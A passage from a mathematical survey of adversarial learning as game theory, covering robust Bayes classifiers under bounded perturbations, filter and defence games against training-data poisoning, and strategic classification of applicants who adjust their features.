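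The matching shows that some classifier does better on these images, but not that a learner could find one that also works on new images. A classifier chosen after seeing the sample can fit chance features of that sample, so the computed value is on average no higher than the value for the whole population. With 2,000 images in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the computed value may be far too low. Defeating every classifier on CIFAR-10 takes a large radius, and Bhagoji and colleagues infer that its classes are better separated, but sparse sampling would also keep the images far apart.

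### When two optimal classifiers count as the same

Two classifiers that disagree only on a set of inputs with probability zero are equivalent when there is no manipulator, but they can have different errors in the radius game. Suppose the learner labels a single point in the middle of the positive region negative. If the data distribution has a density, that point has probability zero, so the ordinary error doesn't change. But the manipulator can move every positive input within ε of that point onto it, and the classifier then mislabels all of them.

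The opposite can also happen. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example in which negative inputs are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4 and make up a tenth of the data. Positive inputs fill the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 1/8, labelling everything positive is optimal, with a worst-case error of 0.1. But the learner can also label any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 negative without changing this error, because the manipulator can move every negative input out of that interval and cannot move any positive input into it.

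Frank therefore calls two optimal classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier between them is also optimal. A classifier is between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense. When the data have a density and ε is positive, this is easier to check, because it holds exactly when all optimal classifiers have the same error on positive inputs under attack.

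In the example with two normal classes, the classifier is unique up to degeneracy only for ε below 1. At ε = 1.5, labelling everything positive and labelling everything negative are both optimal, but only the first classifies the positive inputs correctly.

Since the game is zero-sum, a learner facing the worst attack can use any of the optimal classifiers. The choice matters if the manipulator stays away. In Frank's example at ε = 1/8, the error on unaltered data is 0.1 if the learner labels everything positive and 0.05 if it labels the middle stretch negative. (Frank gives a difference close to 0.2, which can't be right when negative inputs make up only 0.1 of the data.)

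The robust classifier can also be non-unique at every positive radius. In Frank's example, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a quarter of those below zero and three quarters of those above it are positive. The Bayes classifier is unique, with its cut at zero. For any ε up to 1/3, however, every cut between −ε and ε has the same worst-case error, 1/4 + 3ε/4, because moving the cut to the right exposes more positive inputs and protects an equal number of negative ones. These cuts can still differ in their error on unaltered data. At ε = 0.3, that error is 0.25 for the cut at zero and 0.325 for the cut at 0.3.

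Uniqueness also matters for training. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a density, minimising a convex surrogate loss under attack is guaranteed to minimise the number of errors only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

### Finding the classifier on a line

With a single feature, Frank's theorems give a procedure for finding all optimal classifiers. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the densities of positive and negative inputs, each multiplied by its class's share of the data. If a positive region ends on the right at b, moving b slightly further right rescues the positive inputs at b − ε and exposes the negative inputs at b + ε. At an optimum the two effects balance, and a similar condition applies to the left end a:

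p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε), p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

At ε = 0 both conditions reduce to p₁ = p₀, which holds at the boundary of the Bayes classifier. A second condition on the slopes rules out points where the error is at a maximum:

p₀′(b + ε) ≥ p₁′(b − ε), p₁′(a + ε) ≥ p₀′(a − ε).

The learner lists the points that satisfy these conditions and forms every classifier whose regions end at them. It needs to consider only regions longer than 2ε, because the manipulator can move any input out of a shorter one. It then groups equivalent candidates and compares their worst-case errors.

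Frank applies this to densities that are straight lines between −1 and 1, with p₁(x) = (1 − x)/3 and p₀(x) = (1 + x)/6. Two thirds of the inputs are positive, and they are more common on the left. The condition for a right end gives

(1 − b + ε)/3 = (1 + b + ε)/6, so b = (1 + ε)/3.

The condition for a left end gives a = (1 − ε)/3, but this point fails the slope condition. Three candidates remain. Labelling everything negative gives an error of 2/3, labelling everything positive gives 1/3, and labelling only the points below b positive gives 2(1 + ε)²/9. The last has the lowest error until ε = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225, where its error reaches 1/3.

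| ε | Best classifier | Worst-case error | Error on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Positive below 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | Positive below 0.367 | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| 0.2 | Positive below 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.223 |
| 0.3 | Positive everywhere | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The worst-case error rises smoothly up to the takeover and is constant after it. The error on unaltered data hardly changes until the takeover, then jumps by almost half. This learner loses nearly all the accuracy it gives up for robustness at the takeover radius, which is also the only radius where the optimal classifier isn't unique.

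In another of Frank's examples, both classes are normal with mean zero, but the positive class is narrower. The learner labels an interval from −b to b positive. Let the standard deviations be 1 and 2, and let 40% of the inputs be positive. The boundary condition then gives

b = [5ε + 4√(ε² + 0.432)]/3.

The interval widens from ±0.88 at ε = 0 to ±1.05 at ε = 0.1, and the interval's worst-case error rises from 0.356 to 0.398. Labelling everything negative has an error of 0.4 at any radius, so it becomes the better choice above ε ≈ 0.106. Frank states that the interval is optimal at every radius, but this is true only if at least half of the inputs are positive. As ε grows, the interval's error approaches the share of negative inputs, while the error from labelling everything negative stays equal to the share of positive ones.

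### Why regions merge

Both takeovers reduce the number of separate regions, and Frank proves that a larger radius never increases that number. The theorem applies to one-dimensional data whose density is supported on an interval, provided both classes can occur everywhere in that interval. It holds for the positive and negative regions separately, so once the robust classifier is constant, it stays the same at every larger radius.

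The proof compares two radii, ε₁ and a larger ε₂. Suppose the best classifier at ε₂ has a positive region from a to b where the best classifier at ε₁ labels everything negative. At ε₂, this region protects the positive inputs between a + ε₂ and b − ε₂, and exposes the negative inputs between a − ε₂ and b + ε₂. The learner facing ε₁ could add a copy of the region, shortened by ε₂ − ε₁ at each end. The shorter region protects the same positive inputs against the weaker manipulator and exposes fewer negative ones. If including the region lowers the error at ε₂, adding the copy would lower the error at ε₁, which contradicts the optimality of the classifier there.

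### The boundary as a moving curve

García Trillos and Murray follow the boundary continuously, starting from the Bayes classifier. Differentiating the condition at b with respect to ε gives its speed:

db/dε = −[p₀′(b + ε) + p₁′(b − ε)] / [p₀′(b + ε) − p₁′(b − ε)].

At ε = 0 the numerator is the slope of the total density p₀ + p₁, and the denominator is positive. As ε grows from 0, the boundary therefore first moves towards places with less data, where the manipulator can push fewer inputs across it.

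In the paper's example, half of the inputs are positive, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest are negative, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier labels the interval from −2.57 to 1.24 positive. Solving the boundary conditions at radius ε = 0.2 shows that the robust classifier labels the interval from −3.10 to 1.39 positive. The left boundary moves by 0.53, more than twice the radius, because data are scarce there.

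In most of Frank's examples, by contrast, the boundary stays within ε of the Bayes boundary. She proves that it must when the total density is constant on an interval and the densities are continuous, and also, under mild conditions, when the two classes never occur at the same point. If the boundary stays this close and the number M of positive intervals doesn't change, robustness adds at most 4εMK to the error on unaltered data, where K is the largest value either density takes.

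With more than one feature, the curvature of the boundary matters too. Measured outwards from the positive region, the initial speed is

−(slope of p₀ + p₁ + (p₀ + p₁) × curvature) / (slope of p₀ − p₁),

where both slopes are taken straight across the boundary, and the curvature is the sum of the boundary's curvatures in all directions along it. The curvature term pulls in bulges and makes the boundary shorter. To first order in ε, the manipulator adds the errors in a strip of width ε on each side of the boundary, so its effect equals ε times the boundary's length, with each part weighted by the amount of data there. A learner facing a weak manipulator therefore chooses almost the same classifier as one who penalises long boundaries.

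Measurements on neural networks are consistent with this. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds that training on attacked images moves the boundary further from the data and makes it less curved. But networks can't represent every possible region, so the equation doesn't apply to them directly.

García Trillos and Murray prove that, in one dimension, following the equation gives the best classifier for all sufficiently small ε, under mild conditions on the densities. They show that the classifier is optimal by constructing a matching between the classes that attains the same value. The method fails once the number of regions needs to change, because the equation describes only small movements of an existing boundary.

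One of their own examples shows the failure. The data fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, and the chance that an input is negative equals its distance from the centre. The Bayes classifier labels the inner disc of radius 1/2 positive. In the radius game, the boundary condition gives a disc of radius

r = [1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²)]/4.

At ε ≈ 0.089, this disc has shrunk to a radius of 0.35, and labelling everything negative becomes better than using the disc. But the formula still gives a disc until ε ≈ 0.104, so a learner who followed it between these two values of ε would have the wrong classifier.

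In higher dimensions, García Trillos and Murray also have to assume that the equation has a smooth solution. Smooth densities don't guarantee that the initial boundary is smooth. If four normal clusters sit at the corners of a square, with each class at two opposite corners, the Bayes boundary consists of two lines that cross in the middle, and the curvature there is undefined.

### Results in higher dimensions since 2024

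Frank's paper left open most questions about uniqueness in higher dimensions. For data with a density, it showed that every optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose positive region is a union of balls of radius ε, and also to one whose negative region is. It didn't show that a single classifier can have both properties, or how the number of regions changes with the radius.

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) studied how far the robust boundary can be from the Bayes boundary as ε falls to zero. The earlier bound in d dimensions was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost useless when d is large. For example, with ten features and ε = 0.01, ε^(1/12) is 0.68.

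Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, replace the earlier bound with one whose exponent doesn't depend on the dimension. Within any bounded part of the space, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. They assume that the densities are continuous and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. This condition makes the Bayes classifier unique.

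The proof works by removing a ball from one of the classifier's regions and comparing the worst-case errors before and after. If the classifier's boundary were too far from the Bayes boundary, removing a suitable ball would lower the error, so the classifier couldn't have been optimal. This argument doesn't require the solution to be smooth.

The dimension still affects the constant, which grows in proportion to d in the smooth case. For example, the disc becomes a ball in d dimensions, and its boundary initially moves inwards d − 1 times as fast as ε grows, because a ball curves in d − 1 directions at once. With ten features, a small increase in ε therefore moves the boundary by about nine times that increase.

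Morris and colleagues prove similar bounds for a learner who has only a sample, but their proof requires up to about ε^(−3d) observations, which is 10³⁰ for ten features and ε = 0.1. A learner may need far fewer.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) distinguishes the error due to learning from a sample and the error due to the attack. The error due to the attack depends on the direction in which the class probabilities change least smoothly, and in the worst case the learner can't avoid it even if it knows the whole distribution. Under some attacks, a classifier that learns as fast as possible on unaltered data learns more slowly than necessary.

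The new distance bounds don't determine whether the optimal classifier is unique, because several optimal classifiers that aren't equivalent could all lie close to the Bayes boundary. Morris and colleagues also don't know whether the robust boundary is itself smooth, and García Trillos and Murray need it to be smooth to track it as the radius grows.

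## Poisoned training data: how strictly to filter and whether to defend

A manipulator who can add records to a training set can damage a model before anyone uses it. The usual response is to discard records that look out of place, but a filter strict enough to catch the bad records also removes good ones. The learner has to decide how strict the filter should be and, if a defence takes substantial resources, whether to have one at all. Each decision can be modelled as a game in which no pair of fixed choices by the learner and the manipulator is stable.

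### The filter game

In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ou and Samavi (2019) treat the choice of filter as a zero-sum game. The manipulator inserts N points (its budget) into the training data and decides how far each one lies from the centre of the genuine data. The learner picks a filter radius t and discards every point further than t from the centre. Both choose at the same time.

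An inserted point at distance r does harm E(r) if it survives the filter. The harm grows with distance, because outlying points distort the model most. The filter also costs the learner Γ(t) in lost genuine data, and this cost rises as t shrinks. The learner's loss, which is also the manipulator's gain, is

(the sum of E(rᵢ) over all inserted points with rᵢ ≤ t) + Γ(t).

The manipulator gains from Γ because it only wants the model to be inaccurate, and lost genuine data helps with that.

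Suppose that no point can be further than 1 from the centre, that N surviving points at distance r do total harm hr, and that the filter costs c(1 − t). With h = c = 1, the players chase each other as follows:

1. Without a filter, the manipulator puts all its points at distance 1 and does harm of 1.
2. The learner sets the filter just inside 1. This removes every inserted point and almost no genuine data.
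3. The manipulator moves its points just inside the new filter, and the learner tightens it again. Each round costs the learner a little more genuine data.
4. Once the points are closer than 0.5, removing them costs more than the harm they do, so the learner drops the filter and accepts the harm.
5. The manipulator moves its points back to distance 1.

Wherever the players stop, one of them can gain by moving, so this example has no pure equilibrium.

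### The boundary case in the proof

Ou and Samavi write in their abstract that they prove no pure equilibrium exists, but their proposition is only that one is "very unlikely to exist". The proof uses two distances, T_a and T_d. Inserted points closer than T_a do no harm, and tightening the filter below T_d makes the learner worse off. The proof rules out a pure equilibrium unless T_a = T_d, a case Ou and Samavi set aside as very uncommon.

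T_d depends on where the manipulator puts its points, as the paper notes, so T_d and T_a can coincide more often than two unrelated distances would. The learner never gains by filtering inside T_a, where there is nothing harmful to remove. As the learner tightens its filter, the manipulator moves its points inward. If they reach T_a before filtering does the learner more harm than good, they stop there and the two distances coincide.

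For example, suppose that inserted points within distance 1 are harmless, that each point let in from further out does one unit of harm, and that discarding all genuine data beyond 1 does four units. The manipulator puts its ten points just beyond 1, closer in than any genuine point beyond 1. The learner filters at 1 and loses four units. A looser filter would either change nothing or let in ten units of harm, and a stricter one would discard more genuine data. The manipulator can't gain by moving its points, because points inside the filter are harmless and points outside it are discarded. This is therefore a pure equilibrium, and it exists whenever the manipulator has at least four points.

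A year later, Ou's thesis, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack* (2020), restated the proposition without "very unlikely". In the new version, a pure equilibrium exists only when T_a = T_d. Ou adds that a filter with such an equilibrium must be very effective, since the manipulator has nothing left to gain. He reports finding one for handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. The filter was based on principal component analysis and allowed points more distance in directions where the genuine data vary a lot. When it removed 30% of the data, the attack had almost no effect, and his algorithm returned that single filter as the learner's best strategy. The abstract's claim is therefore too strong, although the chase rules out a pure equilibrium in many cases, including the example with h = c = 1.

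### How the learner mixes

Glicksberg's existence theorem for mixed strategies doesn't apply here, because the payoff jumps when the filter passes an inserted point. Ou and Samavi instead use Philip Reny's theorem for games with such jumps. In a zero-sum game, it requires each player to be able to secure almost the same payoff when the other's choice shifts slightly. The learner can do this by tightening the filter slightly, and the manipulator by moving its points slightly closer in. The argument also treats Γ as continuous, although real data sets are finite, so Γ moves in steps.

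At equilibrium, the learner's probabilities satisfy an indifference condition. For every radius t that the learner uses, the product

E(t) × (probability that the filter radius is t or larger)

must be the same. A point at distance t survives only if the filter is at least that loose, so this product is the expected harm it does. If the product were lower at one radius than at another, the manipulator would put no points there. The learner could then loosen that filter slightly and keep more genuine data at no risk.

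For the example with harm hr and cost c(1 − t), the condition gives an exact solution. The strictest filter the learner uses has radius t₀ = e^(−h/c). For every t between t₀ and 1, the learner sets the radius at t or more with probability t₀/t, so it doesn't filter at all with probability t₀. An inserted point then does the same expected harm at any distance from t₀ to 1. The manipulator spreads its points over the same range with a density proportional to 1/r, which makes every filter in the range equally good for the learner. The value of the game is c(1 − t₀).

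The table compares this value with the loss under the best fixed filter when the manipulator knows the filter. Losses are in multiples of c. Since h is proportional to N, the budget increases down the table.

| h/c | Strictest filter t₀ | Loss with the best fixed filter | Loss with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

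Mixing helps most when the harm from an unfiltered attack is about equal to c, the loss from discarding all the data that might be poisoned. When one is much larger than the other, a fixed filter does nearly as well. The value of the game rises with the attacker's budget but never exceeds c, because the learner can always discard that data.

Only the learner has to randomise in this example. The harms of separate points add up, so a manipulator with many points can spread them over different distances, with the same effect as choosing one distance at random. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) uses a similar equivalence in a zero-sum game about trimming incoming data, in which a rational collector trims only while the benefit exceeds the loss of accuracy. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*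 (2025) also finds a mixed equilibrium, in a game about corrupted sensor readings. In that equilibrium, the learner sometimes sets its cutoff one step inside the manipulator's values and sometimes uses a threshold that keeps large genuine readings.

### The test on spam data

Ou and Samavi tested their mixture on Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails. They trained a support vector machine on 3,220 emails and tested it on the other 1,381. The manipulator controlled 20% of the training data and placed its points at the edge of the filter, or at the edge of any of the filters if the learner mixed several. Ou's thesis gives the figures for the best fixed filter.

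| Learner's strategy | Share of data removed (probability) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed filter | 20% | 84.8% |
| Two radii | 5.8% (0.512), 15.7% (0.488) | 85.6% |
| Three radii | 5.8% (0.333), 9.4% (0.333), 16.3% (0.334) | 86.1% |

Using more than three radii made little further difference. The gain from mixing is 1.3 percentage points, or about 18 test emails, and the standard error of a single accuracy figure on a test set this size is about one point. Ou also seems to have tried fixed filters only in steps of ten percentage points, so an intermediate setting, such as removing 15%, might have closed part of the gap.

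The two mixtures are hard to reconcile with the indifference condition. Under that condition, the first mixture implies that a point at the edge of the 5.8% filter does about twice as much harm as one at the 15.7% edge, and the second implies that it does about three times as much harm as one at the 16.3% edge. For both to be right, the harm would have to drop by a third between 15.7% and 16.3%, so at least one of the mixtures is probably some way from the equilibrium.

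In the thesis, Ou compared mixed and fixed filters in five more settings, and the mixed filter did better in all of them, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. In most of these comparisons, Ou deducted 0.2 points of accuracy for every 1% of genuine data removed. The type of filter mattered more than mixing. On the same Spambase split, the best fixed filter based on principal components reached 88.3%, 3.5 points above the best one based on plain distance.

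### Guarantees for a fixed filter

Two years before the filter game, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had asked how much damage any attack could do to a learner whose filter is fixed and known. The learner has n clean points, and the manipulator adds αn more, so α here is the number of added points relative to the clean ones. The learner discards whatever falls outside a permitted region and fits a model w to the rest. Their bound on the learner's loss is

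min over w of [average loss of w on the clean data + α × (largest loss of w on any permitted point)].

The second term contains a single worst point because the manipulator does best by putting all its points in one place against a given model. Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound by playing the game in rounds. In each round, they find the worst permitted point for the current model, add it to the attack, and adjust the model. The models give an upper bound on the damage, and the collected points give a lower bound because they form an actual attack.

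If the loss is convex, the gap between the two is at most the model's average regret, which is how much worse it did per round than the best single model in hindsight. This gap shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so it hardly matters whether the model or the attack is chosen first when the filter is fixed and the data set is large.

They applied the method to support vector machines, with a filter that knew the true centre of each class. On two image sets, the MNIST 1s and 7s and a set of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with α = 0.3. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, however, an attack with α = 0.03 raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant, which leaves the manipulator plenty of room inside the permitted region.

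These guarantees depend on two approximations: that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter removes nothing important from the clean data, which amounts to setting Γ to zero. Under the second approximation, a stricter filter can only lower the bound, so a learner can't use the bound to choose how strict to be. When Ou counted the lost data, a plain distance filter on the MNIST digits preserved accuracy only by removing more than half of the genuine points, even with access to the clean centres. The experiments differ, because Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters and Ou's learner had far fewer clean points, but the loss of genuine data is clearly too large to ignore.

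A real learner also has to estimate the centre from data that may already be poisoned. Ou and Samavi assume that a robust estimate, such as a median, solves this if the share of inserted points is small. Steinhardt and colleagues tested ordinary averages. With α up to 0.05, they could still certify that the image sets were safe. With α = 0.3, the inserted points moved the centres enough that the filter accepted points it would have rejected using the true centres. The error on the MNIST digits reached 40%, compared with a certified limit of 7% when the filter knew the true centres.

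Their duality result also fails in this case, because the set of attacks that pass the filter is no longer convex. Two attacks may each shift the filter enough to get through, while an equal blend of them shifts it too little. The same group's next paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), introduced coordinated attacks that got past several common filters.

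### Whether to attack and whether to defend

The filter game assumes that the manipulator always attacks and loses nothing by doing so. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its setting, vehicles jointly train a model to recognise falsified safety messages. They use federated learning, in which each vehicle trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model. A manipulator who controls n of the vehicles can alter their training data so that certain falsified messages later pass as genuine. The learner can screen each vehicle's data for samples whose features don't fit their labels, then relabel or remove them.

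The manipulator decides whether to attack, and the learner decides whether to defend. An attack gains the manipulator u without a defence and d with one, where d is smaller than u, and the learner loses the same amount. Attacking costs the manipulator k_M and defending costs the learner k_L. These costs make the game general-sum. Leaving aside exact ties, there are four cases:

- If k_M > u, an attack never pays. There is no attack and no defence.
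- If k_M < u and k_L > u − d, the defence costs more than it saves. The manipulator attacks and the learner doesn't defend.
- If k_M < d and k_L < u − d, an attack pays even against a defence. The manipulator attacks and the learner defends.
- If d < k_M < u and k_L < u − d, the only equilibrium is mixed.

In the last case, an attack pays only if the learner doesn't defend, and a defence pays only if the manipulator attacks, so the players would chase each other through all four combinations. At equilibrium, each player's probability leaves the other indifferent:

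probability of attack = k_L/(u − d)

probability of defence = (u − k_M)/(u − d)

To see the effect of the budget, suppose an attack on n vehicles costs 3 and gains 2n without a defence or n with one, and the defence costs 1. These numbers are in arbitrary units, unlike u and d in the original game, which are probabilities of success and can't exceed 1. The table treats n as continuous.

| n | Probability of attack | Probability of defence | Manipulator's net gain | Learner's loss |
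|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Below n = 1.5, the manipulator would lose by attacking even an undefended learner, and above n = 3 it gains even if the learner defends, so in both ranges the players act with certainty. Between the two, the manipulator attacks with probability 1/n, which keeps the learner indifferent between defending and not defending. This probability falls as the budget grows, because stopping a larger attack saves the learner more. Defending lowers the learner's payoff by 1. At n = 2, it saves 2 whenever there is an attack, so the learner is indifferent when attacks happen half the time. At n = 2.5, the learner is indifferent when they happen 40% of the time. If the manipulator attacked more often than this, the learner would always defend, and the manipulator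 would lose by attacking.

Throughout this range, the extra budget gains the manipulator nothing, and the learner's expected loss stays at 2. At n = 3, the loss jumps to 4, and it keeps rising as n grows. This jump depends on the assumption that the attack cost doesn't grow with n. If each vehicle cost 1.5 to attack, the total cost would lie between n and 2n, and the equilibrium would be mixed for every n above 1. The learner would defend half the time, and attacks would become rarer as n grew.

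Sagduyu and colleagues found that, without a defence, attacks on more vehicles succeeded more often. With their defence, the success rate stayed low and accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed. They conclude that the defence shifts the game towards equilibria without attacks. In their model, a better defence can make attacks less frequent but can't stop them altogether. If it deterred every attack, the learner would save money by switching it off, and the attacks would resume. The equilibrium without attacks therefore requires k_M > u, where u is the gain when there is no defence.

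A learner who can commit in advance doesn't have this problem. Suppose that at n = 2 it commits to defending with a probability slightly above 1/2. Attacking then has a negative expected payoff, so the manipulator doesn't attack. The learner loses only what the defence itself takes, about 0.5 on average, compared with 2 at the Nash equilibrium. Without commitment, the learner defends with probability exactly 1/2 in equilibrium, which leaves the manipulator indifferent between attacking and not. The manipulator could therefore attack every time without reducing its own expected payoff, which would raise the learner's average loss to 3.5. In the zero-sum filter game, by contrast, the learner's equilibrium mixture guarantees it the value of the game whatever the manipulator does.

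### The same decision for test inputs

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar game about evasion instead of poisoning. The learner chooses between an ordinary classifier and a defended one. The defended classifier is more accurate on altered inputs but less accurate on unaltered ones, so it has a drawback even if it is free to run. The manipulator can alter at most a share m of all inputs, or choose not to attack.

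Suppose that the ordinary classifier is right on 95% of unaltered inputs and 5% of altered ones, and that the defended classifier is right on 87% and 45%. The defence then costs 8 points on each unaltered input and gains 40 on each altered one. If both classifiers cost the same to run, they perform equally well when the altered share is

8/(8 + 40) = 1/6, or about 17%.

If m is below this threshold, the learner should never defend, even if the manipulator always attacks. Samsinger and colleagues use published results on CIFAR-10 images to calculate thresholds of about 17% for one set of classifiers and about 10% for another. The threshold is higher when the defended classifier costs more to run.

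The manipulator's choice depends on its break-even success rate, which rises with the cost of an attack and the penalty for a failed one, and falls with the reward for success. In the example, attacks succeed 95% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 55% of the time against the defended one. If the break-even rate lies between these figures and m is above the threshold, the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, in which both players use both of their options. Samsinger and colleagues prove that it is unique, and their argument follows the players' incentives:

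1. Suppose that there were another equilibrium in which the learner used the ordinary classifier less often.
2. Attacks would then succeed less often than the break-even rate, so the manipulator would stop attacking.
3. Without attacks, the learner would always use the ordinary classifier, which contradicts the first step.

The other cases lead to similar contradictions. With a break-even rate of 75%, the learner uses each classifier half the time. The manipulator alters 1/6 of inputs on average, whatever its budget. Its attack probability falls from 1/3 when m is 0.5 to 1/6 when m is 1, for the same reason as in the vehicle game.

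When attacks require fewer resources or penalties are lighter, the break-even rate falls, and the manipulator always attacks over a wider range of classifiers. Samsinger and colleagues expect this rate to be close to zero in practice because failed attacks are rarely punished. They also consider the mixed equilibrium very unstable, because a small change in one player's probabilities makes the other switch entirely to one option. If the manipulator always attacks, the learner only has to compare m with the threshold.

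In practice, however, neither player knows m, as Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge. They think it may be as low as 1%, though they use 45% in one illustration. With the classifiers in the example, defending when m is 1% lowers the learner's accuracy from 94.1% to 86.6%, and not defending when m is 45% lowers it from 68.1% to 54.5%.

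## Applicants who adjust their features to a decision rule

Many people who alter their data only want a loan, a job or a university place, and don't mean to harm the learner. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this behaviour, and *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) retells its opening example. The number of books in a child's home is linked to success at school, so an admissions office might count them. But books are fairly cheap, and parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

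In the standard model, an applicant with features x sees the rule and displays new features z, chosen to maximise the value of the decision minus the cost of moving from x to z. The true label, such as whether the applicant would repay a loan, stays the same. The applicants together are the manipulator, and the cost of moving serves as their budget. The game is general-sum because a qualified applicant and the learner both want an acceptance.

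In Hardt and colleagues' model, the learner publishes its rule first, knowing how applicants will respond, so the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, the learner takes the displayed features as given and uses the rule that fits them best. A learner that commits first can always publish the Nash equilibrium rule, so committing can't raise its loss as long as applicants respond to that rule as they do at the Nash equilibrium.

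To commit to a good decision rule, the learner has to know the population's true features and the cost of changing them, which the 2016 model assumes is the same for everyone. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops these assumptions and lets the learner adapt over many rounds.

### A cut-off on one score

Suppose true scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and applicants with 0.5 or more are qualified. Anyone can raise their displayed score by up to B, where B is at most 0.5. Raising it takes a little effort, so nobody raises it more than necessary. The learner accepts everyone at or above a cutoff c, and its loss is the share of applicants it misclassifies.

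All applicants with true scores between c − B and c raise them to exactly c, so the learner sees a clump of people at the cut. For a cut between 0.5 and 0.5 + B, its options are as follows:

1. If it keeps the cut, it wrongly accepts the unqualified people in the clump, whose true scores lie between c − B and 0.5. The error is 0.5 + B − c.
2. If it moves the cut just above c, it rejects the whole clump, including qualified people with true scores between 0.5 and c. The error is c − 0.5.
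3. If it lowers the cut, it gains nothing, because everyone who displays a score below c is unqualified.

Keeping the cut at c is therefore a best response when c is between 0.5 + B/2 and 0.5 + B, inclusive. Above that range, some qualified people can't reach the cut, so the learner would lower it. The cuts in this range are the only Nash equilibria.

A learner who commits first picks 0.5 + B. Exactly the qualified applicants can reach that cut, so it makes no errors.

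| B | Cuts at Nash equilibrium | Largest error at equilibrium | Cut under commitment | Qualified applicants who must raise their score under commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 80% |

A larger budget widens the set of equilibria and raises the worst error, but it never harms a learner who commits. It harms qualified applicants instead, because they have to raise their scores more. With B = 0.2, moving the cut from 0.6 to 0.7 quadruples the total amount by which they have to raise them.

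There is a range of equilibria because applicants raise their scores no further than the cut. If raising a score took no effort and everyone raised theirs by the full B, displayed scores would keep their original order, and the only equilibrium would be a cut at 0.5 + B.

### When honest applicants don't adjust

The cut at 0.7 works only if qualified people who score between 0.5 and 0.7 also raise their scores. Dong and colleagues consider this kind of solution undesirable. In their spam example, the best filter might be accurate only if legitimate senders also rewrote their mail to get past it. Dong and colleagues therefore assume that only people with the unfavourable label adjust their features.

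In the score example with B = 0.2, this assumption removes the equilibrium. At any cut from 0.5 up to but not including 0.7, the clump now contains only unqualified people, so the learner gains by raising the cut slightly. At 0.7 nobody unqualified can reach the cut, so nobody moves, and the learner would do better to lower it to 0.5. Commitment doesn't solve the problem either, because every cut between 0.5 and 0.7 has an error of 0.2. Raising the cut within that range rejects one more qualified applicant for each unqualified one it keeps out.

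Applicants may also affect one another. If many parents buy books, the price rises, and if many students claim to be top of the class, the university may check. Hossain and colleagues add such effects to each applicant's cost. The learner still commits first, but the applicants then play a simultaneous game among themselves. This game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium if the cost of a change is proportional to its squared length, the two applicants in any pair affect each other equally, and the total effect is smooth and convex. Then any applicant's gain from changing their own features equals the change in a single concave function, and the only maximum of that function is the only equilibrium.

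Suppose two applicants each gain the amount by which they raise a feature and lose the square of that amount. Each would then raise the feature by 1/2. If each also loses the square of their combined rise, each raises it by only 1/6. A learner who modeled each applicant separately, without the combined loss, would expect three times as much manipulation as occurs.

### When a higher score is earned

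With B = 0.2, the committed learner raises the honest cut of 0.5 by the most that any applicant can gain. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that the same shift works for a score built from several features. Suppose acceptance is worth v, and raising feature j by one unit costs aⱼ and adds wⱼ to the score. An applicant raises the feature with the highest ratio wⱼ/aⱼ and can add at most v times that ratio to the score before the cost exceeds the value of acceptance. With v = 1, weights of 1 and 3 and costs of 5 and 10, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.3, so applicants raise the second feature even though it costs twice as much per unit. If the learner raises its cut by 0.3, every applicant gets the same decision as under the old cut with honest data.

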